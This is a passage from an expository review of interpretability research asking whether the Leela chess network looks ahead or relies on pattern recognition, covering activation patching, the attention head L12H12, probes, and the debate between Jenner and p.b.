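A second output, the value head, uses the same 15 layers to estimate the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. The full engine runs a Monte Carlo tree search that uses the policy output to decide which moves to explore and the value output to evaluate each position it reaches (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, 2025). Moves that start with a high probability or lead to promising positions get more visits, and the engine plays the move with the most visits. Jenner and colleagues removed this search procedure from the system they studied.

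Search does enter into the training. Leela's developers have the engine play games against itself, and they train the policy output to reproduce the share of visits that the search gave to each move. If *N*(*m*) is the number of visits to move *m*, the target is *π*(*m*) = *N*(*m*)/Σ*N*, and training reduces the cross-entropy

−Σ<sub>*m*</sub> *π*(*m*) ln *p*(*m*),

which is smallest when the network's probabilities *p* equal *π*. Suppose the search spent 720 of 800 visits on the knight move in the example. Training would then push the network towards giving that move a probability of 0.9. The target contains nothing about the pawn's capture or the rook on h4, although these are the reasons why the search would prefer the knight move. So if the network represents the rook move, it does so because this helped it match the search's preferences, and not because anyone trained it to output later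 moves.

Leela normally receives the last eight board positions, so a corrupted board would have needed a matching corrupted history. To avoid this, Jenner and colleagues trained the network a little further so that it could work without the history. The modified network was as strong as the original, both on their puzzles and in head-to-head games.

### Positions that call for calculation

Leela might look ahead only in some positions, just as strong human players make many moves by feel and calculate only when the position requires it. Jenner and colleagues therefore looked for positions that are hard to judge by heuristics. They started from 900,000 puzzles on Lichess, which generates them automatically from human games. Each puzzle has a single winning move and comes with its principal variation, the best sequence of moves for both players. They used only puzzles with a principal variation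 of at least three moves.

To filter them, they compared Leela with a much weaker chess network that has only 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle if it passed three tests:

- the weak network gave no more than 10% probability to any of the player's own moves in the principal variation;
- Leela gave at least 50% to each of those moves;
- the weak network gave at least 50% to the opponent's first reply.

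About 22,500 puzzles passed, or 2.5% of the total. Most of the others failed because the weak network could already solve them. Because Leela must solve each puzzle, the researchers know to look for the correct continuation. When Leela fails, it could be representing any of many wrong lines. The test on the opponent's reply has a similar purpose. If Black had two good answers to the knight move, White's next move would depend on which one Black chose, and there would be no single square like h4 to examine.

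The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. Jenner and colleagues chose them by checking that a few puzzles seemed interesting, but did not adjust them in light of the later results. Sandmann and colleagues applied the same criteria and got a similar set of 23,601 puzzles.

Activation patching also needs a corrupted copy of each position. A program produced a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding or removing a pawn, or by moving some other piece to an empty square. It kept those that brought Leela's probability for the correct move below 10% but lowered the weak network's log odds for it by no more than 0.2, a drop that would take a move from 5% to about 4.1%. The program also rejected changes that made the position much better for the player, since these often lower Leela's probability for the correct move by creating an even stronger one, such as capturing an unprotected queen. From the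 remaining candidates, it picked the one that changed the weak network's move probabilities the least.

In the example, the altered square is h6, between h4 and the king on h8, where any piece blocks the rook's check. The knight move looks much the same as before, but it no longer leads to checkmate two moves later. The change should therefore affect the network's assessment of the knight move much more if the network takes the rook move into account than if it relies on the knight move's immediate features.

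### The square where the rook will land

Jenner and colleagues ran Leela on the original position and patched in activations from the corrupted one, one square and one layer at a time. In this example, patching h6 has the largest effect in the early layers, as expected, because h6 is the only square where the two inputs differ. In the late layers, the largest effect comes from g6, also as expected, because the network scores the knight move partly from that square. The unexpected result is in the middle layers, where h4 matters most even though no piece moves there until the third move.

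The same pattern holds on average across the set of puzzles. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect in each puzzle from any of the other 61 squares, excluding the altered square and the target squares of the first and third moves. This comparison is demanding because one of the 61 squares will often matter for some unrelated reason. These maximum effects still averaged only 0.55, enough to take a move from 50% to 37%.

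The third move's target square differs from puzzle to puzzle and is only sometimes near the king, but it always plays the same role in the continuation. In his conversation with Filan, *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner argued that this makes it hard to dismiss the result by saying that the squares happen to be important for other reasons.

Jenner and colleagues repeated the patching, this time measuring the value head's estimate of the probability of winning, and found the same overall pattern. This estimate isn't tied to a particular move, so it provides a check on whether the log odds fell only because a rival move became more attractive. The edits also reduce the network's estimate of how good the position is, as one would expect if they hide a winning continuation.

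The path the information takes also suggests look-ahead. In the example, information about the blocker on h6 seems to reach g6 through h4, the square where the rook would have to stand for the blocker to matter. Attention can connect any two squares directly, so the architecture doesn't require this route. A network that works out the effects of the rook's arrival might well be organised like this, although a sufficiently detailed multi-move pattern would also have to include whether the rook can use h4.

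Two findings are harder to explain. The first is that the target square of the second move, the opponent's reply, has no comparable importance. If the network played through the line one move at a time, the reply should matter as much as the follow-up. Jenner and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, as their filter required, and hiding the opponent's best answer would not make the player's first move look worse. The example can't show whether the second move's square matters separately, because the pawn captures on g6, which is also the first move's target. But the second move's square was no more important in puzzles where the two squares differ, and Cruz found no significant direct role for the opponent's fourth move either. The second finding is that the squares pieces start from are mostly unimportant. The rook's starting square, d4, does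 not matter in the way its target, h4, does. Jenner and colleagues say they do not know why, since the network uses both squares to score a move.

These gaps are evidence against the idea that the network literally simulates the game, one position after another. They are weaker evidence against look-ahead, which does not require a complete simulation.

### Attention from the future move to the present one

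If h4 holds information relevant to the knight move, some part of the network has to carry it to g6. To find that part, Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the 360 attention heads in turn. One head, L12H12 (layer 12, head 12), had a much larger average effect than any other.

Jenner and colleagues then looked at what L12H12 attends to. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 attention weights was the one with which the first move's target square attends to the third move's target square (g6 attending to h4 in the example). They describe the head as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one.

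To test this, they set only that weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, which would lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The order of the layers also fits, since the third move's target square matters most around layers 10 and 11, just before L12H12, and the first move's target square matters most afterwards.

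A single number out of 1.5 million can have a remarkably large influence on the choice of move. But in most of the puzzles, removing it lowers the log odds of the correct move by less than 1.5. L12H12 seems to be one mechanism among several, and Jenner and colleagues think other heads probably do similar work.

It also seems to be a specialised route. In the example, the first two moves land on the same square, because White sacrifices the knight and Black takes it there. When Jenner and colleagues analysed puzzles with and without this feature separately, most of their results were weaker in the puzzles without it but followed the same pattern. L12H12 was an exception. In puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, removing the one weight did less damage than removing the other 4,095. They considered whether the head might instead be sending information to the square of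 the opponent's reply in these puzzles, but cutting that connection had an even smaller effect.

Cruz divided the puzzles more finely and patched each head again.

| Where the first three moves land | Heads with a strong effect |
|---|---|
| First two on one square, third elsewhere (as in the example) | L12H12 above all |
| All three on one square | L11H10 and L11H13 |
| First on one square, second and third together on another | None |
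| All on different squares | None |

In both studies, L12H12 matters mainly in sacrifices and exchanges like those in the example. This weakens the case for one general mechanism that sends information from any later move back to the present. Leela may have several such mechanisms for different kinds of position, or it may handle the other cases with many heads that each contribute a little, an effect that patching one head at a time would tend to miss.

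L12H12 carries information back from the third move, but a network that looks ahead also needs to work out what that move would achieve. To study this, Jenner and colleagues examined a larger group of Leela's heads, which they call piece-movement heads. Each has an attention pattern that closely resembles the moves of one type of piece. In a rook head, for instance, each square attends to the squares on its own row and column. They inspected attention patterns by hand and found 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly over the 15 layers. They left out heads for kings, queens and pawns because these were harder to identify.

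They hypothesized that if a rook is going to land on h4, the rook heads help determine what it would attack from there. To test this, they blocked the information flowing out of the third move's target square, but only in the heads for the piece that makes that move. In the example, this would mean setting to zero every weight in the 29 rook heads that carries information from h4 to another square, except the rook's starting square, d4. The network could then still register that the rook can go to h4, but should no longer register what it would do there.

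They ran this test only on puzzles whose principal variation continues beyond the third move, reasoning that a longer line leaves something to analyse after that move. The example would not have qualified, because it ends in checkmate on h4.

In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the same square in the heads for other types of piece, or blocking a random square, had little effect. These comparisons matter more than the 60% itself, because the intervention removes up to 29 × 63 = 1,827 weights when the piece is a rook, so its effect can't be compared directly with that of removing a single weight in L12H12. If h4 were important only as a square, whatever piece was due to arrive there, cutting its diagonals should also do harm. Since blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect, the damage depends on the combination of the square and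 the piece that will later stand on it.

Of all the experiments, this one comes closest to meeting the condition about evaluation, which requires the agent to predict what its plan would lead to. The network appears to use the lines of attack of a piece that has not yet moved. However, the experiment does not show that the network represents the later position and evaluates it. Piece-movement heads probably have many simpler functions, such as tracking which pieces are under attack now, and the experiment does not show how the network uses the information at the squares that receive it.

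### Reading the third move with a probe

The interventions show that the network needs something on the third move's target square, but not what it is. To find out whether the activations identify the move itself, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe. They modelled it on L12H12. An attention head decides how strongly one square reads from another by multiplying the activations of each square by a learned matrix and comparing the results. (Leela adds a second term, computed from the whole board, but the comparison of the two squares turned out to be enough to find the third move's target.) The probe has the same form:

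Pr(third move lands on *y*) = softmax<sub>*y*</sub>[(*U h<sub>y</sub>*) · (*V h*<sub>1</sub>) + *c*].

*h*<sub>1</sub> stands for the 768 activations on the first move's target square, and *h<sub>y</sub>* for those on a candidate square *y*. The matrices *U* and *V* each compress 768 numbers to 32. For each of the 64 candidate squares, the probe multiplies the two short lists entry by entry and adds up the products to get a score. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The constant *c* is the same for every square, so it does not affect the probabilities. The probe is called bilinear because its score is linear in each of the two sets of activations separately.

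In the example, the probe receives the first move's target, g6, which can be read from Leela's output, and should score h4 highest. A second probe of the same form then receives h4 and should predict d4, the square the piece moves from. Jenner and colleagues trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. Accuracy for the target square mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92% after layer 12, compared with 15% on the copy with random weights. Sandmann and colleagues, using their own version of the puzzle set, got 90% on the trained network.

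The result on the random network shows that the probe could not have reached its accuracy on Leela by itself. This was worth checking because the first probe has almost 50,000 weights and sees nearly 16,000 puzzles in training. On the random network, the probe did learn a little by itself, since guessing evenly among 64 squares would give an accuracy of less than 2%. The other 77 percentage points of its accuracy on Leela depend on what Leela learned in training.

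But Leela's middle layers might also encode facts about the present board, such as which pieces are pinned, how exposed the king is, and which squares each side controls. A probe could combine these facts into a good guess at the third move, even if Leela never does so itself. A random network lacks these learned features, so comparing Leela with one cannot rule this out. It would be more informative to train the same probe on a network that has learned a fair amount of chess but fails these puzzles, such as the weak network used in the filtering.

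The third move may already be legal on the first turn. The network then has to score it as a candidate for the current turn, so the move's target square will carry information about it whether or not the network looks ahead. The probe could be detecting a rook move that looks good now rather than the rook move that comes next. The dependence on the first move's square makes this less likely, but doesn't exclude it.

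The control also does not show that the network uses what the probe finds. The obvious test is to remove the direction in the activations that the probe relies on and see whether Leela stops finding the right move. Jenner told Filan that this often does harm the network's play, but that random changes to the activations do about as much harm. He and his colleagues also have no results in which adding a vector from the probe makes Leela choose a different move, which is the kind of steering Bush and colleagues achieved in Sokoban. The evidence linking the representation to the choice of move therefore comes from the other experiments.

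Jenner agreed that the probe alone would be only suggestive, but argued that the experiments make up for each other's weaknesses. The probe tests directly for future moves but shows only a correlation, while patching and ablation show causal effects that take some interpretation to connect to future moves. This defence is reasonable, since all three methods point to the same square in the same layers. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, because the probe copies the structure of L12H12 and all the experiments use the same selected puzzles.

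### How far the evidence reaches

The selection of puzzles does not undermine the claim that look-ahead occurs, because finding cases where a network does something is enough to show that it can. The first version of the paper, from June 2024, made this argument and called the findings an "existence proof" of learned look-ahead, which the final version changed to "clear evidence". However, the results can't be used to estimate how common look-ahead is. The 92% accuracy, for example, applies to puzzles in which there is one good continuation and Leela finds it, so it does not mean that Leela looks ahead in 92% of positions.

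The effects vary even among the selected puzzles, and Jenner told Filan that some puzzles show no effect at all. He and his colleagues examined some of these by hand and could usually find a reason, but he conceded that this perhaps shouldn't convince anyone else. His best guess is that some look-ahead happens in every position, because circuits are probably hard to switch off completely, but that heuristics alone often determine the move. The experiments can't confirm this guess, since they detect look-ahead only when removing it changes the output.

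The filters also raised the share of puzzles whose first and second moves land on the same square, from 47% in the original Lichess set to 83%. Many of these are sacrifices like the one on g6, which the weak network tends to miss. Nearly all the effects are stronger in these same-square puzzles, so the averages for the whole set mostly describe them and would probably be smaller for an ordinary selection of tactics. The other 17%, nearly 4,000 puzzles, show the same kinds of effect except for that of L12H12, which is the best evidence for how the information travels. The evidence for look-ahead is therefore not limited to sacrifices. Restricting the set to puzzles that Leela solves matters less, because Sandmann and colleagues later found similar signs of look-ahead in puzzles where its final choice is wrong.

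A larger gap is that nobody knows which algorithm the network uses. In the interview, Jenner described two procedures that would fit the results. In one, the network starts from the attractive idea of mate on h4 and looks for a move that makes it possible, which leads to the knight sacrifice. In the other, it starts from candidate first moves, works out a good follow-up to each, and uses the follow-ups to judge the candidates. Both procedures would need the third move's target square and a connection from h4 to g6, but only the second involves comparing lines of play.

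The experiments follow only one line in each puzzle, so they cannot distinguish a network that compares several continuations from one that follows a single promising line and falls back on a safe-looking move if that line fails.

Jenner and colleagues also tried something closer to a test of search, which they never published. They set up a few positions with two different first moves that each led to checkmate, and intervened on the network's handling of these moves. When they disrupted one move, the network still evaluated the position as winning. When they disrupted both, the evaluation fell by more than the sum of the two separate effects. A program that scored a position by its best available option would behave this way, since it would still have a winning move after losing one of the two. If the network instead added up many heuristics that each contributed a fixed amount, the combined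 drop would equal the sum of the separate ones. But a handful of positions arranged by hand is very little evidence, and Jenner said they had no easy way to find enough such puzzles for a real experiment.

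## Search or pattern recognition in the chess network

Jenner and colleagues followed one line in each puzzle, so their experiments can't show whether Leela compares several lines. The experiments also don't rule out that Leela recognises a familiar configuration whose features include the squares of later moves, without working out the line at all.

Cruz extended the experiments to longer lines, and then to positions with two good continuations.

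### Longer lines, sorted by where the pieces land

Cruz labels each puzzle by the target squares of its moves, numbered in the order they first appear. A move to a square already used repeats that square's number. The knight sacrifice described earlier (knight to g6, pawn takes on g6, rook to h4) therefore belongs to the set 112. A line that uses three different squares belongs to 123. In the set 122, the opponent replies on a new square and the player captures there.

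The same notation covers longer lines. In 11223, for example, the player sacrifices a piece on one square, sacrifices another on a second, and then moves to a third. When Cruz patched the target square of the last move in such lines, the size of the effect depended on how that move related to the two before it.

| How the last three moves relate | Three-move set | Five-move set | Effect of patching the last move's square |
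|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player lands elsewhere | 112 | 11223 | Strong |
| All three land on different squares | 123 | 11234 | Moderate |
| The opponent moves elsewhere, and the player captures there | 122 | 11233 | Weak |

The ordering is the same for the third move and the fifth, so Leela seems to handle both in similar ways.

The evidence is weaker at the seventh move. Lichess has few suitable puzzles of that length, so Cruz loosened the filters to get 2,200. The looser filters allowed the weak comparison network to give the correct first move a probability of up to 20%, and they ignored its prediction of the opponent's reply. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect in most sets, and the ordering in the table held only partly. In the set 1123456, a probe for that square did only slightly better on Leela than on a network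 with random weights.

Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of Leela's look-ahead. This count includes both sides' moves, so it covers the player's current move and their next three.

One probing result is some evidence against the idea that Leela simulates a line of play move by move in its activations. In the set 12345, probes decoded the opponent's fourth move less accurately than the player's fifth. A program that simulates a game has to choose the fourth move before the fifth. Leela seems to have clearer information about where its own pieces will go than about the opponent's replies that allow those moves.

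The attention head L12H12, which carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's, also works over longer distances in some puzzle sets. In 11223, it carries information from the fifth move's square to those of both the first and the third. It has little effect in other sets. Leela relies on a different head, L12H17, in 11222, and no single head stands out in 12233 or 12234. L12H12 has more influence when the line ends in checkmate, and L12H17 has more when it doesn't. Even in 112, where L12H12 matters most among three-move puzzles, patching the whole head lowers the log odds of the correct move by only 0.73 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to about 33%.

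Cruz proposes that L12H12 responds to certain patterns of captures wherever they occur in a line, whether at moves 1–3, 3–5 or 5–7. This explanation describes most of the results, although Cruz says the set 12334 contradicts it. Both sides of the debate about look-ahead can use it. Reusing one mechanism at several depths is what a general procedure would do, but a mechanism that depends on who captures where, and on whether mate is near, looks more like a collection of learned tactics.

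L12H12 also can't step through a line of moves by itself, because it runs only once per forward pass. It can only collect information from several later squares at the same time. In sets like 11223, L12H12 sends information from the fifth move's square to the third move's, and L13H3, a head in the next layer, sends information from the third move's square to the first's. The two heads could form a short relay, which would resemble the way a search program passes results back up its tree. However, Cruz's ablations remove one connection at a time, so they don't show whether the heads work as a chain.

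### Two lines at once

To test whether Leela considers alternatives, Cruz looked for puzzles in which it favors two first moves, each with its own follow-up. Leela had to give each first move a probability of at least 0.3. After either move, it had to give one reply at least 0.7, and then one follow-up at least 0.7. One of the two lines had to be the puzzle's solution, which had to be three moves long and not end in mate. The first and third moves of the two lines had to use four different squares, since otherwise patching could not distinguish the lines. Of 4,062,423 puzzles, only 609 met all the conditions.

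For each puzzle, Cruz made a corrupted position in which both first moves were still legal but Leela rated them much lower. Patching the square of B's first move consistently raised the probability of A's first move, which is unsurprising because Leela scores B's first move partly from that square. More interestingly, making the future of one line look worse also tended to favour the other line. Patching the square of B's *third* move often raised the probability of A's first move, and patching the square of A's third move often helped B.

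Part of this follows from arithmetic. Leela turns its scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so any loss for B is a gain for the other moves. If A and B are the only serious candidates, with scores *s<sub>A</sub>* and *s<sub>B</sub>*, then

log odds of A = *s<sub>A</sub>* − *s<sub>B</sub>*.

A patch that lowers *s<sub>B</sub>* by 1 and leaves *s<sub>A</sub>* unchanged raises A's probability from 50% to 73%. So the rise in A may show only that B's first move depends on B's third, and it doesn't show that the network compared A with B before the output.

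In these puzzles, the later squares of two rival lines matter in the same forward pass. If Leela followed one line and had a safe move in reserve, the later squares of the reserve line shouldn't matter. The effects are smaller than in puzzles with one line, and the four groups of puzzles that Cruz reports contain only 36, 111, 49 and 71 examples. Leela also had a noticeable preference for one of the two moves in half to two thirds of the puzzles.

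L12H12 seems to treat the lines separately. When both contain the capture pattern it responds to, it connects the third move to the first within each line but not across lines. This is consistent with search, since an ordinary search program also scores each branch separately and compares the scores at the end. The final step that turns Leela's scores into probabilities could serve as that comparison. But two recognised patterns would compete in the same way, each adding to the score of its own first move. The experiment is good evidence that Leela represents more than one continuation. Whether this amounts to search depends on how Leela computes each score, which the experiment doesn't test.

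Cruz also wanted puzzles in which Leela's top two moves both force mate with a sacrifice of the 112 kind. Lichess's database had none, so Cruz composed a few. In one simple position, Leela chose neither mate, although L12H12 weakly connected the right squares. After Cruz changed the position to discourage some tempting rook moves, Leela preferred the mates and L12H12 attended to the relevant squares much more strongly. L12H12 also connected the two lines, which it had not done in the Lichess puzzles.

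Cruz suggests that such positions may never have appeared in Leela's training. If so, the missed mate is evidence of pattern recognition, since a program that reliably calculates three moves ahead would find a forced mate even in an unfamiliar position. But a handful of handmade positions is weak evidence, and Cruz says that the study as a whole can't determine whether Leela is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

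### The case for multi-move patterns

The most developed argument for patterns came from a chess player who writes as p.b., in the discussion under the forum post in which Jenner and colleagues announced their paper. It uses the knight sacrifice as its example and can be put in four steps:

1. Look-ahead is a general procedure. It predicts likely moves, goes through the positions that result and assesses them.
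2. A network can learn the sacrifice without this procedure. It learns that knight to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen is ready to reach the h-file. With more training it learns exceptions, such as a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the check, or a black knight on g2 that guards h4.
3. The learned pattern depends on h4, because the rook has to be able to land there. Erasing the information on h4 would therefore spoil the prediction even if the network calculates nothing.
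4. So experiments that find this information, and show that the choice of move depends on it, can't distinguish a pattern from look-ahead. The two differ in how the information got there.

On this view, the difference shows up in unfamiliar cases. Suppose no training position showed a piece blocking the rook's mate. A network that relies on patterns might still have a circuit that detects that the bishop can reach h6, but nothing would connect that to the knight move. A network that looks ahead would get to the position after the rook move, find the block, and reject the sacrifice.

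The third step is right, and it is a serious problem for any interpretation that relies on the patching results alone. The fourth claims more than the third supports, because the experiments also provide some evidence about how general the mechanisms are. Jenner replied that the same mechanisms operate across a broad range of positions, citing mainly the attention heads. One weight in head L12H12 connects the third move's square to the first move's square wherever they are on the board. We would have little reason to expect this if Leela had learned each tactic separately.

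p.b. answered that patterns can share general circuits, such as one that determines whether a piece can reach a square. Jenner agreed that there are intermediate cases but thought they formed a continuous range. A network could learn the sacrifice for the exact squares in the example. It could learn a version that also works in mirror image, with the king on a8. It could learn that the pawn on h7 is "effectively pinned", so that it doesn't really protect g6 against any piece. Further steps of this kind lead eventually to a general algorithm, and Jenner guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle.

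### A test on composed problems

In September 2024, p.b. tried to test the argument on the full Leela network, including the output that estimates the chance of winning. If Leela picks the first move of a mating combination because it has found the mate, that estimate should also be high, but if it has only recognised a likely-looking move, the estimate may not reflect that the position is won.

The test used problems by chess composers, who aim for solutions that are hard to guess. The positions rarely resemble those of real games. p.b. collected 193,704 problems from the website of a German problem society and removed those with invented rules. A conventional engine then confirmed the solutions of 54,424. In many of these, White is winning easily and the difficulty is finding the fastest mate, which nobody trained Leela to do. Keeping only positions with a single winning move left 1,895,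 of which 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten. Problem composers count only White's moves, so a "mate in four" is seven moves long in the terms used here.

Leela found the first move in just over half of the problems. It solved deeper mates more often than shallow ones, although human solvers and search programs find deep mates harder. Its estimated chance of winning averaged about 40% for mates it solved, whatever the depth, and about 30% for those it missed, and the two distributions looked similar. When White was far behind in material, the average estimate dropped to zero even in problems that Leela had solved.

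These estimates are the strongest part of the test. A player who had found a forced mate would rate the position as a win, not at 40%, or at zero because of a missing queen. In most of these problems, Leela evidently chose the right move without detecting that it wins.

The result about depth is weaker. p.b. suggests that composers of short problems have fewer moves in which to put a surprise, so they tend to put it in the first. If so, depth and guessability vary together in this collection, and the success rate can't separate their effects. Cruz's results also suggest that Leela's look-ahead extends only to about the seventh move, or mate in four. Beyond that, Leela would have to rely on heuristics whether or not it also searches.

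Jenner replied that the problems are probably so hard that Leela fails to work out many of them, and that it gets the first move right partly by luck, because the move is natural enough to find without the tactic behind it. He and his colleagues had used a weaker network to filter such cases out of their own puzzles, so a correct answer to one of those is better evidence that Leela has found the tactic. The value head's response to patching in those puzzles is further evidence of this.

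p.b. had considered using the same filter but expected a different objection, that it would select the very puzzles that networks of this type are bad at. Both worries are fair. Filtered puzzles can show that look-ahead occurs, but unfiltered problems from outside the training distribution give a better idea of how much Leela can do with it. Another useful set of cases is the puzzles whose solutions Leela finds and then discards, which Sandmann and colleagues studied.

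### What remains in dispute

The two views ended up closer than the titles of the posts suggest. p.b. accepted that the results are consistent with a mixture in which the network relies mostly on patterns and look-ahead occasionally helps. Jenner thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength. He had said earlier, under the Jenner and colleagues post, that the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions than in the filtered puzzles, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions. He also expected most of the network's parameters to store knowledge and patterns. He objected mainly to p.b.'s claim that the test *rules out* a substantial role for calculation, because the test also used a special kind of position.

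p.b. and Jenner still disagree about whether calculation differs in kind from pattern recognition. p.b. thinks a network passes a turning point when it learns a search algorithm. It would then need less stored knowledge, so training should start to remove that knowledge, as happens in some toy tasks. p.b. doesn't think this has happened in Leela. Jenner doesn't see where such a turning point would be. He imagines a range from a literal lookup table to brute-force search with no heuristics, and places Leela far from both ends.

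Much of the disagreement between p.b. and Jenner et al. is about terminology, and neither side could name an experiment on which their predictions would clearly differ. p.b. uses "look-ahead" only for something like human calculation, in which a player deliberately imagines moves and examines the resulting positions. Jenner et al. require only that the network represent future moves and use them to choose the present one. Leela probably meets their standard in some positions, since it handles many different squares and pieces with shared machinery, which is hard to explain if it has only memorised separate tactics. There is no good evidence that it meets p.b.'s standard, and the composed problems are some evidence that it usually doesn't.

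### Other networks that play without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, asked how closely a network could imitate a search program. They had the engine Stockfish 16 evaluate moves in positions from 10 million games and trained transformers to predict its evaluations. The largest transformer, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess. It found every move of the solution in 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles.

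Memorised positions can't explain this, because fewer than 1.41% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data. Ruoss and colleagues argue from this result that large transformers should be regarded as approximating algorithms rather than as "mere" pattern recognisers. Strong play on new positions doesn't establish that, because a multi-move pattern also applies to positions the network has never seen, as long as they share the relevant features.

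The imitation was also incomplete. Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per move solved 99.8% of the puzzles, and in a tournament between programs it rated over 400 points higher than the largest network. In the same comparison, Leela's policy network solved 88.6% of puzzles alone and 99.6% when combined with tree search. Explicit search evidently still improves play beyond what a forward pass achieves.

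If a network used each extra layer to calculate one step further, deeper networks should keep getting better. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers while keeping the parameter count fixed. Puzzle accuracy was 79.5% with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. A reader of the Leela post took this as a sign that such networks learn only shallow look-ahead. This is weak evidence, because depth also affects how well training works, and in the same experiment a network with 4 layers did worse than one with 2.

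A study of the board game Go shows that the appearance of look-ahead can be misleading. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Haoxing Du, 2023) examines Leela Zero, a Go network whose training, like Leela's, used the results of tree search. Du chose a tactic called the ladder, in which the attacker threatens capture with every move and the defender has only one reply each time. The stones form a staircase across the board, and the defender loses all its stones in the staircase when it reaches the edge, unless another of the defender's stones stands in the way. Beginners learn to read a ladder by following the staircase to its end, so reading one seems to require looking many moves ahead.

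Du made 50 pairs of positions that differed in whether such a stone, a "ladder breaker", was present. Leela Zero gave the ladder move an average probability of about 40% without a breaker and 3% with one, so it could evidently read these ladders. When Du patched activations between the paired positions, channel 118 accounted for 79.9% of the effect through its activations in the first five of the network's 40 blocks. Some other channels looked as if they were playing the ladder out, but the patching showed that they did not matter.

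In this network, information can travel only two points across the board per block. Channel 118 responds to the breaker almost as soon as the information can arrive, which leaves little room for playing out a long sequence. The channel hardly changed when Du moved a stone so that there was no longer a ladder, so it doesn't record an imagined ladder. Du concludes that the network reads ladders with simple heuristics, which is plausible because a ladder follows a predictable diagonal and a stone along it usually determines whether the ladder works. However, Du tested only simple breakers and found only part of the circuit that produces the signal in channel 118.

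The ladder case is only partly comparable to chess, because Leela's activations on the squares of future moves passed the causal test that the ladder-like channels failed. But the ladder case shows that a network trained on search results can use a shortcut to get the answer to a long calculation, and that activations resembling the calculation may play no part in producing the answer.

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation*, trained small language models to play tic-tac-toe by reinforcement learning. The best model chose an optimal move in about three quarters of positions. Nagar and Tan used probes to see what had changed inside the models, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The probes perfectly identified whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed, both before and after training. Probes for the strategic situation, such as a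 guaranteed win or a threat the player must block, scored 0.69 before training and 0.68 after, so the models had learned to play much better without representing strategy any more clearly.

The models also treated equivalent positions inconsistently. When Nagar and Tan rotated or reflected a board, the best model chose the corresponding move only a little over half the time. Drawing the board with text characters instead of describing it in words reduced its accuracy from 73% to 44%. These results suggest that the model relies on how the input looks. The study is weak evidence about Leela, a specialised network that learned a much harder game. It also measured activations at the end of the prompt, so it would miss any reasoning in the text the models then wrote. Still, it is a case in which better play came with no sign of the representations that look-ahead would need.

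### Experiments that would separate the two

The cleanest test would withhold one combination of familiar parts from training. In the running example, a researcher could remove every position in which a defender stops a mate by dropping a piece back to block, while keeping ordinary bishop moves and ordinary blocked checks. The researcher would also have to remove positions from a few moves earlier, because Leela's training targets come from search, so the target for the knight move already reflects whether Black can block. After training, the researcher would check whether the network rejects the sacrifice when a bishop stands on d2.

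p.b. proposed a variant in which one network learns both to choose moves and to predict whether a position contains a forced mate. The researcher removes a single tactic from the mate-prediction data only. A network that looks ahead could still follow its own good moves to the end and recognise the mate, while p.b. expects that a real network would almost never do so. Jenner expected success if the tactic was narrow and was unsure about a broad one, such as every mate on the back rank. He also noted that a network is more likely to succeed if its two outputs share most of their computation. Success would therefore be hard to interpret unless the researcher controlled how much they share.

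Nobody has yet published either experiment on Leela. The closest work is *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, in which Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter chess network without any positions that can arise only when a pawn promotes, such as those with three white queens or with two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the network on such positions.

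| Test positions | Legal moves | Agreement with Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with unseen sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary positions from games | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions with too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Artificial boards with up to 15 knights and 4 rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The small drop on puzzles shows that the network's tactical skill doesn't depend on having seen the exact set of pieces. This is evidence against reliance on very specific patterns, but the network could still rely on broader ones, because an extra queen in the corner may not affect the tactic. On the artificial boards, the network usually moved the pieces correctly but was poor at choosing good moves. Only 13.8% of its choices were among Stockfish's top ten. A program that calculates ahead would do much better, although agreement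 with Stockfish is a harsh measure on a board where many moves may win.

Another approach is to alter the rules, which Cruz suggests for future work. Mészáros and colleagues tried Chess960, which shuffles the pieces in the starting position, and Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king. In Chess960, their network adapted to some extent but played worse than programs that search. Changing how a piece moves would be less informative than it seems, because pattern recognition and look-ahead could both use the same circuit for that piece's movements.

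Changing the objective avoids this problem. In a helpmate, the pieces move normally but the two sides cooperate to mate one of the kings, so most knowledge about good moves becomes useless. p.b. suggested training Leela briefly on helpmates to see how quickly it learns them. Jenner expected it to learn faster than a new network would, but mostly by reusing things closer to pattern recognition than to search, so speed alone wouldn't show whether Leela searches.

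In any test on unfamiliar positions, researchers could repeat the patching experiments as well as count correct moves. If the network solved a tactic absent from its training data, and its choice of move still depended on the square of the third move, a stored pattern for that tactic could not explain the dependence.

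## Chess solutions that the network finds and then discards

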